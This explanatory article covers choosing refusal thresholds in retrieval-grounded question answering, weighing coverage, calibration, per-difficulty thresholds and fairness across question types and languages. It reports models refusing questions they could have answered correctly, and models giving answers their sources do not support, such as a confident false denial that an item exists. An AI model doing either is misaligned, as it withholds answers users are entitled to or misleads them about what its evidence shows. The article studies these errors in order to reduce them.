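# Setting the Answer-or-Refuse Threshold by Question Difficulty in Retrieval-Grounded Question Answering, and the Risk of False Refusals

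## The decision to answer or refuse, and its two kinds of error

In retrieval-grounded question answering, a language model answers from documents rather than from memory alone. A search component picks passages from a fixed collection, the corpus, and the model writes an answer from them. The usual name for this in the literature is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It suits material the model did not see in training, such as a company's internal manuals or last week's news.

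When the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, the system should refuse by telling the user that the evidence is insufficient. This is separate from refusing harmful requests. A refusal rule can make two kinds of error: it can allow an unsupported answer, which contains a claim that the sources do not back, or it can cause a false refusal, which withholds an answer that the system could have got right from its sources. Most rules compare a score with a threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

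The problem of deciding when to refuse is older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern recogniser should reject an input rather than risk a wrong label. In 2018, the reading test SQuAD 2.0 brought the same choice to question answering by including questions that look answerable from a passage but aren't.

### One question from start to finish

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the example question "When was Parasite's director born?" Suppose the corpus has three passages on the subject. One names Bong Joon-ho as the director of *Parasite*, another gives Bong's birth year as 1969, and the third mentions an award the film won in 2019.

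The search component first ranks passages by how closely they match the question, then gives the top few to the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a semantic search returns its best matches even if the answer is not in its index, whereas a web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page.

Then the model drafts an answer. If it has the passages on the director and the birth year, the draft should be "1969". If it has the passages on the director and the award instead, the draft is harder to predict. The model might answer "1969" from its training, or "2019" because that is the only year in the passages.

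Next the system computes a support score, a number estimating how well the evidence backs the answer. It may come from the search component, the model's confidence, or a separate checker that reads the question and the passages. Some checkers run before the answer is drafted, so the system can refuse without first writing one. For example, the good pair of passages might score 0.90 and the poor pair 0.35.

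Finally, the system compares the score *s* with the threshold τ. It answers if *s* ≥ τ and refuses otherwise. At τ = 0.60 it answers from the good pair and refuses on the poor one. At τ = 0.30 it answers both times. At τ = 0.95 it refuses both times, so a user whose question had perfect evidence gets no answer. A varying threshold replaces the fixed τ with τ(*q*), which depends on the question *q*.

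Chen and colleagues instructed 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters to say when the evidence was insufficient, and tested them on 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 without. Every model answered some questions it should have refused and refused some it should have answered. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest, answered 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages and refused 0.3% of those with sufficient ones. Phi-4 did best on the questions with insufficient passages but still answered 40.0% of them, and it refused 18.3% of the questions with sufficient passages. These models are small by current standards, so the rates may not hold for larger ones. The more lasting problem is that an instruction produces one fixed mix of the two errors, while a threshold lets the operator choose the mix.

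### The possible outcomes

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of refusal in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, sorts outcomes by whether the system should have refused and what it did. The table below adapts this scheme to retrieval-grounded answering, where *N*₁ to *N*₅ are the numbers of questions in each cell.

| | System answers correctly | System answers wrongly or without support | System refuses |
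|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Right answer (*N*₁) | Wrong or unsupported answer (*N*₂) | False refusal (*N*₃) |
| **Unanswerable question** | (cannot occur) | Unsupported answer (*N*₄) | Correct refusal (*N*₅) |

A complication with the empty cell is that a model that sees only the director and award passages may write "1969" from memory. The answer is correct, but if the passages are the only permitted source, it is unsupported and belongs in *N*₄.

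*N*₃ also needs careful interpretation, because the survey's measure of over-refusal counts every refusal of an answerable question, including some that spared the user a wrong answer. Strictly, a refusal is false only if the system could have answered correctly, so a tester has to make the system answer anyway and grade the draft. The survey's formulas are inconsistent on this point, since the one for recall (the share of necessary refusals that the system made) counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a case where the system should have refused.

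An unsupported answer does not always look like a guess. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, built a test from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*, keeping only pages from before 31 March 2025 in the corpus and asking about items that the wiki documented later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer, 4, is not in the corpus. Gemma 4 31B correctly refused, replying that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions and did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, answered 8 points. Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and so provided 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor. A corpus that stops in March cannot show that an item doesn't exist in July, so this last reply is unsupported even though it sounds cautious. Thakur and colleagues do not count such denials as correct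 refusals.

### Answerable from which source

The rows of the table depend on the word "answerable", which has at least three meanings. In the *Parasite* example, if the search component misses the passage with the birth year, the system has only the director and the award, and it refuses.

Whether the refusal is correct depends on which source the system is permitted to answer from. The refusal is correct when judged against the retrieved passages, because none of them gives Bong's birth year. It is false when judged against the whole corpus, which contains the year, although the search failed to find it. It is also false when judged against the model's memory, if the model learned the year in training.

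Such disagreements are common. Thakur and colleagues wrote 700 questions with answers in their corpus, and their default search returned the target passage among its five results for 91.0% of them. For the other 63 or so, unless another retrieved passage contained the answer, a refusal is correct given the retrieved passages but counts as a false refusal given the whole corpus. Better search might prevent those refusals, but changing the threshold will not fix them.

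A model can sometimes answer correctly from memory when the retrieved passages don't support an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient when they support some plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. Leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Refusing all those questions would be correct if judged by the passages alone, but it would lose the correct answers the models could have given. Models can make the same error without being told to refuse. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when every retrieved document is irrelevant, models tend to refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

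So an operator has to decide which source the model may answer from before counting errors. The retrieved passages are usually the sensible reference for tuning a threshold, because the score can reflect only the evidence in them. Users may care more about the whole corpus, since someone who knows that the manual covers a fault will call a refusal false whatever the search returned. The model's memory counts only where the operator allows its use, and allowing it would defeat the purpose of citing sources in many legal or medical settings.

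### Coverage and the error rate among answers

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. The error rate among answers, which the literature calls selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong or unsupported. In terms of the table, with *N* for the total:

- coverage = (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₄) / *N*
- error rate among answers = (*N*₂ + *N*₄) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₄)

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, 700 of them answerable. It answers 560 of the 700 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and refuses the other 100. It also answers 60 of the 300 unanswerable questions and refuses the other 240. Coverage is 66%, and the error rate among answers is 100 out of 660, or about 15%. Neither figure shows that the system refused one in seven answerable questions, so the false-refusal rate, *N*₃ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃), should also be reported.

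*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a system called SABER across the full range of thresholds. For each question, the underlying model produces one answer from memory and another from a supplied passage. Two small neural networks use the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that each answer is correct. SABER gives the answer with the higher estimate, or refuses if both estimates fall below the threshold. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

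| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 61.2 | 22.8 |
| 0.30 | 74.3% | 21.0% | 58.7 | 15.6 |
| 0.50 | 65.1% | 16.3% | 54.5 | 10.6 |
| 0.70 | 57.0% | 12.7% | 49.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 41.2% | 7.8% | 38.0 | 3.2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 mostly withholds wrong answers. Of the 9.7 additional answers withheld per 100 questions, about 7.2 were wrong and 2.5 right. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.95 withholds 23.9 more, but about 16.5 of those were right. The error rate falls all the way down the table, so anyone looking only at that column would keep raising the threshold without seeing how many right answers were being withheld.

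SABER's score estimates whether an answer is correct, not whether the passages support it. A true answer from memory counts as a success even if the passage contradicts it. If answers had to come only from the passages, the error rates could be higher than the table shows. The test is also unusual because Zhu and colleagues supplied the passages instead of searching for them, and many are deliberately misleading. The trade-off should carry over to other systems, though probably with different percentages.

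### Calibration and AUROC

Coverage and error rate describe a score together with a threshold. Two further measures describe the score alone.

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of success, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. With a calibrated score and τ = 0.8, the system answers only when the estimated chance of being right is at least 80%. Raw model confidence is often poorly calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy on six question sets, none of them involving retrieval. Confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%.

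AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

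Scores can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Halving a set of well-calibrated scores makes them poorly calibrated but doesn't change their AUROC. If a system is right 70% of the time and gives every question a score of 0.7, its scores are calibrated overall but have an AUROC of 0.5, and with any threshold the system will either answer every question or refuse every question.

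Papers sometimes confuse calibration with ranking. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a model's confidence as "well calibrated" based on AUROC values, which measure ranking and cannot establish calibration. They gave Qwen2.5-32B multiple-choice medical questions without retrieval and used its confidence to decide whether to search. The AUROC was 0.781 on questions from the US licensing exam and 0.891 on a broader biomedical set, but fell to 0.506 on specialist questions, of which the model got only 14.8% right. When ranking is that close to chance, raising the threshold reduces coverage but leaves the error rate among answers about the same.

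If easy questions tend to score high and hard ones low, a single AUROC over a mixed set of questions can look respectable even when the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only sufficient and insufficient cases built from the same example.

### Why one threshold may not suit every question

Using a single threshold assumes that a given score means the same thing for every question. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) illustrates how this assumption can fail with two searches whose top passages have the same similarity score, 0.85. In one search, the top passage scores well above the rest and is the right one, while in the other, the scores are nearly equal and the search has failed. Any fixed cut-off on the top score must treat both searches the same way.

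A model's confidence scores can be systematically too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. In one of their tests, Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked for a guess at the age of death and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the real probabilities from US life tables. On the one-year version, the hardest, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. On the 20-year version, the average estimate was 80.5% and the real figure 92.0%.

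Predicting lifespans is very different from reading passages, but it allows difficulty to change while the kind of question stays the same. With a threshold of 0.85 on stated confidence, the system refuses a typical 20-year guess that has a 92% chance of being right. With a threshold of 0.30, it gives a typical one-year guess that has about a one in ten chance of being right. An operator who wanted both kinds of answer to meet the same standard of actual accuracy would need a different threshold for each, or a score already corrected for difficulty.

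## When the threshold should change with difficulty, and in which direction

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. From that comparison, an operator can calculate the lowest probability of being right at which the system should answer. The calculation does not include question difficulty, so an operator needs some further reason to vary the threshold with difficulty.

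### The cost rule

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong or unsupported answer costs *c* points and a refusal costs *r* points. If *p* is the probability that the draft is right, answering earns 1 with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected value of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). Refusing is always worth −*r*. The system should answer when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) ≥ −*r*

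which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (*c* − *r*) / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 4 and *r* = 0, the system should answer if the chance of being right is at least 0.8. With *c* = 1 the threshold drops to 0.5, and with *c* = 9 it rises to 0.9. A penalty for refusing lowers the threshold, so *c* = 4 and *r* = 1 give 0.6. If a refusal is penalized as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer. Tests that give no marks for either a wrong answer or a blank create the same incentive.

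The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Its standard version assigns no penalty to a correct label, a penalty of 1 to a wrong one and a fixed penalty to a rejection, so the machine should reject whenever the chance of error exceeds the rejection penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a rejection penalty of 0.2, which gives the same threshold of 0.8 as *c* = 4 and *r* = 0 do here. It also notes that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold *p* falls. The decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, so errors in the score affect it only if they move a question across the threshold.

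Difficulty affects the decision only through *p*, the chance of a right answer. Hard questions have a lower *p*, so the system refuses them more often at the same threshold. If the support score is calibrated for every type of question, one threshold is enough.

Many operators can't put a number on the harm of a refusal, and would rather cap the error rate among answers or fix a minimum coverage. Neither goal by itself calls for more thresholds. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy has the same form, a single cut-off on the expected loss from answering, whether the goal is to minimise the total loss from errors and refusals, maximise coverage under a cap on overall error, or minimise error at a guaranteed coverage. When all errors are equally bad, that is a cut-off on *p*.

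### Three reasons to vary it

A single threshold is not enough if the score is miscalibrated differently across question types, if wrong answers or false refusals do more harm on some questions than on others, or if each type must meet its own target.

**Miscalibration.** A score can be too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones, as the models' confidence was in Michael and colleagues' lifespan test. For example, the answer to an easy question with score *s* might be right with probability *s* + 0.1, and the answer to a hard one with probability *s* − 0.1. At *c* = 4 and *r* = 0, the system should answer when *p* is at least 0.8, which means a score of at least 0.7 on an easy question and at least 0.9 on a hard one. If the two types are equally common at every score, the errors cancel, and a calibration check that pools all the questions would show perfect calibration.

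A single threshold of 0.8 leads to the wrong decision on two batches of questions. The first is 100 hard questions with scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, which the system answers. Their chances of being right run from 0.7 to 0.8, so about 75 drafts are right and 25 wrong. Refusing them all would withhold 75 right answers but avoid 25 wrong ones, for a net gain of 25 × 4 − 75 = 25 points. The second batch is 100 easy questions with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, which the system refuses. About 85 of these drafts would be right, so answering them would gain 85 − 15 × 4 = 25 points. With the pair of thresholds, the system refuses the hard batch and answers the easy one. Coverage stays the same, while wrong answers fall from 25 to 15.

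The gain depends on *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer. At *c* = 2, refusing the hard batch saves 50 points but loses 75, a net loss of 25. The cut-off on *p* is then 0.67, so the score thresholds should be about 0.57 and 0.77, and the system should answer both batches. An operator who copies thresholds from a system with a higher penalty will therefore refuse too many questions.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, made the general argument for varying a classifier's threshold. Chow's proof assumes exact probabilities. A higher threshold corrects for estimates that are too high, and a lower one corrects for estimates that are too low. They tested this with a classifier that labelled 10,944 pixels from images of English farmland as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. Using a separate threshold for each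 label gave higher accuracy than using a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%.

That result doesn't show that five thresholds would beat one on new images, because Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to report the accuracy. A single threshold is the special case where all five are equal, so the best five can never do worse than the best one on the data used to choose them.

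An operator can correct the score instead of varying the threshold. Subtracting 0.1 from every hard question's score, adding 0.1 to every easy question's score, and using a single threshold of 0.8 produces the same decisions as using thresholds of 0.9 for hard questions and 0.7 for easy ones. Correcting the score is probably easier to maintain, because the operator has only one threshold to update if the relative harm of wrong answers and refusals changes.

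**Costs.** In the formula, *c* and *r* can differ between questions. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for instance, the cost of refusing is a function of the input. *c* might be 9 for a wrong drug dose and 1 for a wrong opening time, which gives thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5.

This is a reason to vary the threshold with the stakes, not with difficulty. A question about a dose can have high stakes and still be easy, because the dose may be printed in bold on the first retrieved page. Where stakes and difficulty are linked, harder questions could need either a stricter or a looser threshold. Users may find it harder to spot a mistake in the answer to a complex question, which raises *c* and makes the threshold stricter. They may also have no other way to find the answer, which raises *r* and makes it looser. Costs for individual cases are hard to estimate in any setting. For that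 reason, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) used one cost for every defendant in its analysis of bail decisions, although its mathematics would have allowed the cost to vary.

**Separate targets.** An operator may have promised an error rate of at most 5% on tax questions and the same on pension questions. If tax answers are wrong 2% of the time and pension answers 12%, the operator has broken that promise even if the average over both is 5%. Separate targets can require separate thresholds even when the score is perfectly calibrated, and which way the thresholds move depends on the type of target.

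### Which way the threshold moves

This example isolates the effect of targets by assuming that the score equals *p* for every question. It uses 100 easy questions with *p* spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and 100 hard ones with *p* spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9. The table compares four goals. Each cell gives the figure for easy questions, then for hard ones, except in the last column, which gives the total score over all 200 questions at *c* = 2 and *r* = 0. The false-refusal rate is the share of right drafts that the system withholds.

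| Goal | Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers | False-refusal rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most points at *c* = 2 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 67% / 39% | 17% / 22% | 26% / 49% | 46.9 |
| At most 20% errors overall | 0.64 / 0.64 | 72% / 44% | 18% / 23% | 21% / 44% | 46.5 |
| At most 20% errors in each type | 0.60 / 0.70 | 80% / 33% | 20% / 20% | 15% / 56% | 45.3 |
| 20% false refusals in each type | 0.63 / 0.48 | 74% / 69% | 18% / 31% | 20% / 20% | 38.2 |

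Capping the error rate in each type makes the threshold stricter for hard questions. The cap applies to the average, and the easy type has many near-certain answers to offset its doubtful ones, so the system can lower its threshold to 0.60 and still average 80% right. No hard question has better than a 90% chance of being answered correctly, so the threshold for that type can go no lower than 0.70. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) introduces HG-CRC, which takes this approach by capping the error rate in each group of questions.

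Equalising false-refusal rates lowers the threshold for hard questions. Right answers to hard questions tend to score lower, so the system withholds more of them at any shared threshold. To bring the hard type's false-refusal rate down to 20%, the operator has to accept drafts with slightly less than an even chance of being right. The same happens when the system offers a list of candidate answers that is meant to contain a right one. The best right candidate tends to score worse on hard questions, so the list must admit weaker candidates, as in the CFC method from *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026).

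An error target can also apply to each answer instead of to the average. If the operator requires every answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right, the threshold is 0.8 for both types of question and doesn't need to vary. "No more than 20% errors" can mean either kind of target, so an operator should decide which one applies before tuning.

Miscalibration can hide which type of question faces the stricter standard. With the score from the earlier example, which is 0.1 too low for easy questions and 0.1 too high for hard ones, the last row's cut-offs of 0.63 and 0.48 on *p* become score thresholds of 0.53 for easy questions and 0.58 for hard ones. The score threshold is higher for hard questions even though their cut-off on *p* is much lower. An auditor therefore can't tell from the raw thresholds which type is treated more strictly, and needs the actual success rate at each threshold.

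### Which rule is fair

Fairness is owed to people rather than to questions, and a question's difficulty often depends on who is asking. Someone with a rare disease, or a tenant in a small jurisdiction, may ask mostly questions that are hard for the system.

A long dispute about US bail decisions has the same structure. COMPAS is a program that scores arrested people on how likely they are to be rearrested. The news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of black defendants had been scored as high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. These false alarms correspond to false refusals, since both treat a good case as too risky.

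Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that such a gap is not in itself unfair. COMPAS scores were calibrated, so a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. But 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, and a single cut-off on a calibrated score gives more false alarms in the group with the higher rate. Long gives the example of a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude those with long strides, and a given stride predicts height equally well for both sexes. They might wrongly exclude 40 of 80 shorter men but only 20 of 100 shorter women. To equalise those rates, they would have to exclude some women with the same stride as men they accept, even though both are equally likely to be too tall.

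Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through optimisation. They showed that, without a fairness constraint, the rule with the greatest benefit applies one threshold to the true probability, which also holds everyone "to the same standard". Requiring equal false-alarm rates or equal detention rates leads to a different threshold for each group and reduces the benefit. The last column of the table shows the same loss on a small scale.

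The objection that like cases should be treated alike applies to varying the threshold in either direction. With separate error caps, the system in the table answers an easy question when its answer has a 65% chance of being right, but refuses a hard question with the same chance. With equal false refusals, it answers a hard question at 50% but refuses an easy one at 60%.

Under the single threshold in the table's first row, 22% of answers to hard questions are wrong, compared with 17% for easy ones. Users see the answer but not the estimated probability that it is correct, so someone who asks only hard questions gets less reliable answers without knowing it. Separate caps for easy and hard questions make answers equally reliable for all users, but people with hard questions get fewer answers.

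The case for equal false refusals resembles a standard that Hardt and colleagues called equal opportunity, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues summarise. Among people who merit the good outcome, each group should have the same chance of getting it. By the same reasoning, a user whose question the system could have answered correctly should not lose that answer just because the system usually fails on similar questions. But the same users then receive more wrong answers (31% in the table).

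Experiments in which people made decisions using lists of candidate answers suggest that this trouble is real. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), giving every group the same chance that its list contained the right answer required longer lists for difficult groups, which put them at a disadvantage. People's results were much more closely related to list length than to that chance, and the paper recommends equalising length instead. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) starts from the same finding and looks for methods that narrow the gap in length.

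A single threshold on a score corrected for each question type seems the best default, with separate caps where the operator has promised certain users a given accuracy. But the argument for this default takes each question's *p* as given. If questions about one region's rules fail because the operator indexed those documents badly, treating questions with equal *p* the same way leaves a fixable fault in place.

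### When refusing more lowers accuracy

A higher threshold may not produce more accurate answers for the group that most needs them, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained standard classifiers on five sets of images and texts in which a misleading clue usually went with the right label. In one set of chest X-rays, for instance, most patients with fluid around the lung already had a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube and miss the untreated patients. Jones and colleagues then raised the confidence threshold step by step and tracked accuracy in each group.

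As the model refused more, average accuracy rose on all five sets. On CelebA, where the task was to judge hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy fell in the worst-served group. On three other sets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, refusing half of the examples raised the worst group's accuracy only from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The worst groups would have had higher accuracy even if the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions had been kept at random.

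The explanation depends on what Jones and colleagues call the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Refusing removes the cases nearest zero and leaves those at both ends. If the margins in one group follow a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1, 84% of the group's predictions are right before any refusals. If the model refuses whenever its confidence is below 1, accuracy rises to 96%, because most of the remaining cases are at the positive end. If the curve is instead centred on −0.5, accuracy starts at 31%, and the same threshold lowers it to 18%, because the model's most confident predictions for this group are mostly wrong. For a broad family of symmetric curves that includes this one, Jones and colleagues proved that refusing more helps a group if more than half of its predictions were right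 at the start, and hurts it if fewer than half were.

The one-half mark may not carry over to open-ended questions. A model can get most of them wrong and still score its wrong drafts lower than its right ones, in which case a higher threshold helps. A more general risk is that the system is confidently wrong on some type of question. In retrieval-grounded answering, this might happen when the search returns a passage about a different person with the same name. A stricter threshold for that type would remove hesitant right answers and leave confident wrong ones, so an operator should first check that right drafts outscore wrong ones within the type. If they don't, the operator can either refuse the whole type or find a better way to score drafts.

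Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy: training models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst. This brought the groups' accuracies before any refusals closer together, and refusing more then improved accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels on the training data. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found the same problem in predicting yearly medical costs, where making fewer predictions reduced the error for women but increased it for men, the minority in that data. They proved that every group's error falls as coverage falls if the information used for prediction implies the same expected outcome, and the same variance around it, for each group. This condition is close to the one under which a single threshold suffices, so correcting the score can help with both problems.

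Choosing a different score may only replace one disparity with another. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compared confidence scores in models that match images with text. On bird photographs, when the models answered 80% of images, a score based on the gap between the model's top two choices made coverage 2.5 to 5.5 times more unequal across groups than a score based on the top choice alone. But the top-choice score raised the overall error rate, and on a second set of images it increased errors in the worst-served setting by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

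### Evidence from language models

Work on language models has looked mostly at differences between languages. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) tested refusal on questions that models answer from memory. It found that models are better at refusing in some languages than in others, and that asking a model to criticise its own answer in related languages narrowed the gap between widely used languages and those with less training data.

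Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of a single threshold in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They took 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, and sent them to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity as multiple-choice questions, without retrieval. The services gave a probability for each of 59 options for what the user wanted. A request went through automatically if the top option had a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise went to a person. OpenAI's model chose the right option for "hey siri what's the time" with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English version went through automatically.

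More generally, among requests that a service got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Lower accuracy in the other languages explains only part of the difference in coverage, since English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points after Yao and colleagues adjusted every language to the same share of right answers. For OpenAI's model, the usual summary measure of calibration error did not differ detectably between languages.

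They also give a formula that any operator can use to count right answers withheld, as a share of all questions:

right answers withheld = accuracy without refusals − coverage × (1 − error rate among answers)

For OpenAI's model in English this is 78% − 59% × 94.9%, or about 22%. In Swahili it was 32%.

Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, aiming for a 5% error rate among the requests that passed. English coverage was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average of the other languages. Separate error caps need not even out coverage, because a question type with fewer near-certain answers reaches the cap sooner (see the table of goals above). The right correction also depended on the task. At the shared threshold of 0.9, the error rate on voice requests was at most 8.2% in every language. When OpenAI's model judged whether one sentence followed from another, the error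 rate among answers in Urdu reached 29%, so Urdu would have needed a much stricter threshold for that task.

Machine-translating every request into English before scoring it helped most. When Yao and colleagues did this, the gap on requests handled correctly in both languages shrank to between 0.8 and 1.4 points at the 0.9 threshold. With separate thresholds and the 5% target, English's lead in coverage fell to between 6.7 and 13.7 points, though for OpenAI's model the other languages' coverage rose too little to distinguish from chance.

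## Scoring whether the evidence supports an answer

A support score can come from the search component, a comparison of the draft answer with the retrieved passages, a judgement of whether those passages are enough to answer the question, or the model's own confidence. Each of these can fail on hard questions, and changing the threshold fixes only some of these failures.

### Retrieval scores

The search component has already scored every passage, so using its scores requires no extra computation. Most current systems use dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. A passage's similarity score measures how closely its embedding matches the question's. Popular toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex let developers drop every passage whose similarity falls below a fixed cut-off.

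A passage's similarity to a question mostly reflects whether they share a topic. For example, a passage about *Parasite* winning Best Picture matches almost every word of the question "Which film won Best Picture the year before *Parasite* did?" but doesn't contain the answer, *Green Book*.

In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft and colleagues used 11 search methods and 28 datasets to measure how well the top similarity score predicts whether the top 25 results include at least one relevant document. Depending on the method, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 on ordinary topical questions, but only from 0.52 to 0.61 on questions that need logical reasoning. For reasoning questions, a threshold on the top score therefore does little better than refusing at random.

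The spread of the scores is more informative. If *s*₁ is the highest score, *s*ₖ the *k*-th highest and σ the standard deviation of the top *k*, two simple measures are:

- score gap = *s*₁ − *s*ₖ
- normalised deviation = σ / (mean absolute value of the top *k* scores)

Both searches in the earlier example had a top score of 0.85. The first might return scores of 0.85, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.59, and the second 0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.83. The gap would then be 0.26 for the first search and 0.02 for the second, and the normalised deviation would be about 0.15 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

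With *k* = 25, the gap raised the AUROC on logical questions to between 0.61 and 0.65. The choice between measures of spread made little difference for dense retrieval but mattered more for BM25, an older method that matches keywords. On questions with time constraints, BM25's top score had an AUROC of 0.47, its gap 0.53 and its normalised deviation 0.60.

Holdcroft and colleagues also tested whether these scores predict right answers. Qwen3.6-27B was told never to refuse and answered 1,384 logical questions from the top five passages, and GPT-4o graded the answers. On average across 14 search methods, 63.5% were right. Keeping only the 10% of questions with the highest top scores raised accuracy to 65.8%, while keeping the 10% with the largest gaps raised it to 74.1%.

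That improvement requires withholding many right answers. At 10% coverage, the system gives about 7 right answers per 100 questions and withholds 56. At 50% coverage, accuracy with the gap is 68.8%, or 34 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 32 if the system refused half the questions at random. The gap's AUROC for answer correctness was only 0.57. One likely reason is that the model answered some questions from memory, which no search score can reflect.

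Results also differ widely between search methods, which the averages don't show. With Qwen2, accuracy was 39.1% on the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, compared with 65.8% when the model answered every question. With RaDeR, the top score worked better than the gap. An operator would have to repeat the test on their own search component before trusting either measure.

Some questions also need more than one passage, so finding one relevant document is not enough. The question about the birth year of *Parasite*'s director, for example, needs two. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) reports that on MuSiQue, a set of such multi-hop questions, its search missed at least one needed passage 39.5% of the time.

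Thresholds on the top score may not carry over to new documents either. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests searches of software repositories for files relevant to a task, with the threshold set on some repositories and applied to others. Refusing seemed to help a keyword method when the test included artificially altered cases, but it helped none of the three methods tested on naturally occurring cases.

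### Checking the answer against the passages

Retrieval scores ignore the draft. Another approach is to compare the draft with the passages, either by the similarity of their embeddings or by entailment. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. For a draft with several sentences, a common score is

support = min over sentences *r* ( max over passages *d* ( P(*d* entails *r*) ) )

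so each sentence gets credit from its best passage, and the whole draft is only as well supported as its weakest sentence.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested both kinds of check on answers that people or benchmarks had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their source. For each dataset, Sinha used conformal prediction to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of the unfaithful answers. This method guarantees that rate on average for new answers of the same kind, but it doesn't limit how many faithful answers the check flags. In a refusal rule, flagging a faithful answer usually means a false refusal.

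Sinha made unfaithful answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, by swapping in answers from other questions. A combination of similarity and entailment checks caught 96% of them and flagged no faithful answers. On HaluEval, which contains plausible errors written by ChatGPT, the same combination flagged every faithful answer. It flagged 88% of faithful answers on RAGTruth, a collection of errors from several models, and 50% on a set of short biographies. With the target on HaluEval lowered to catching 80% of errors, it still flagged 90% of the faithful answers.

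The difference is visible in the average scores, where higher means less supported. Swapped answers averaged 0.49 and faithful ones 0.11, while on HaluEval hallucinated answers averaged 0.33 and faithful ones 0.30. A wrong date or a misattributed claim barely changes what a sentence is about, so it has little effect on the score.

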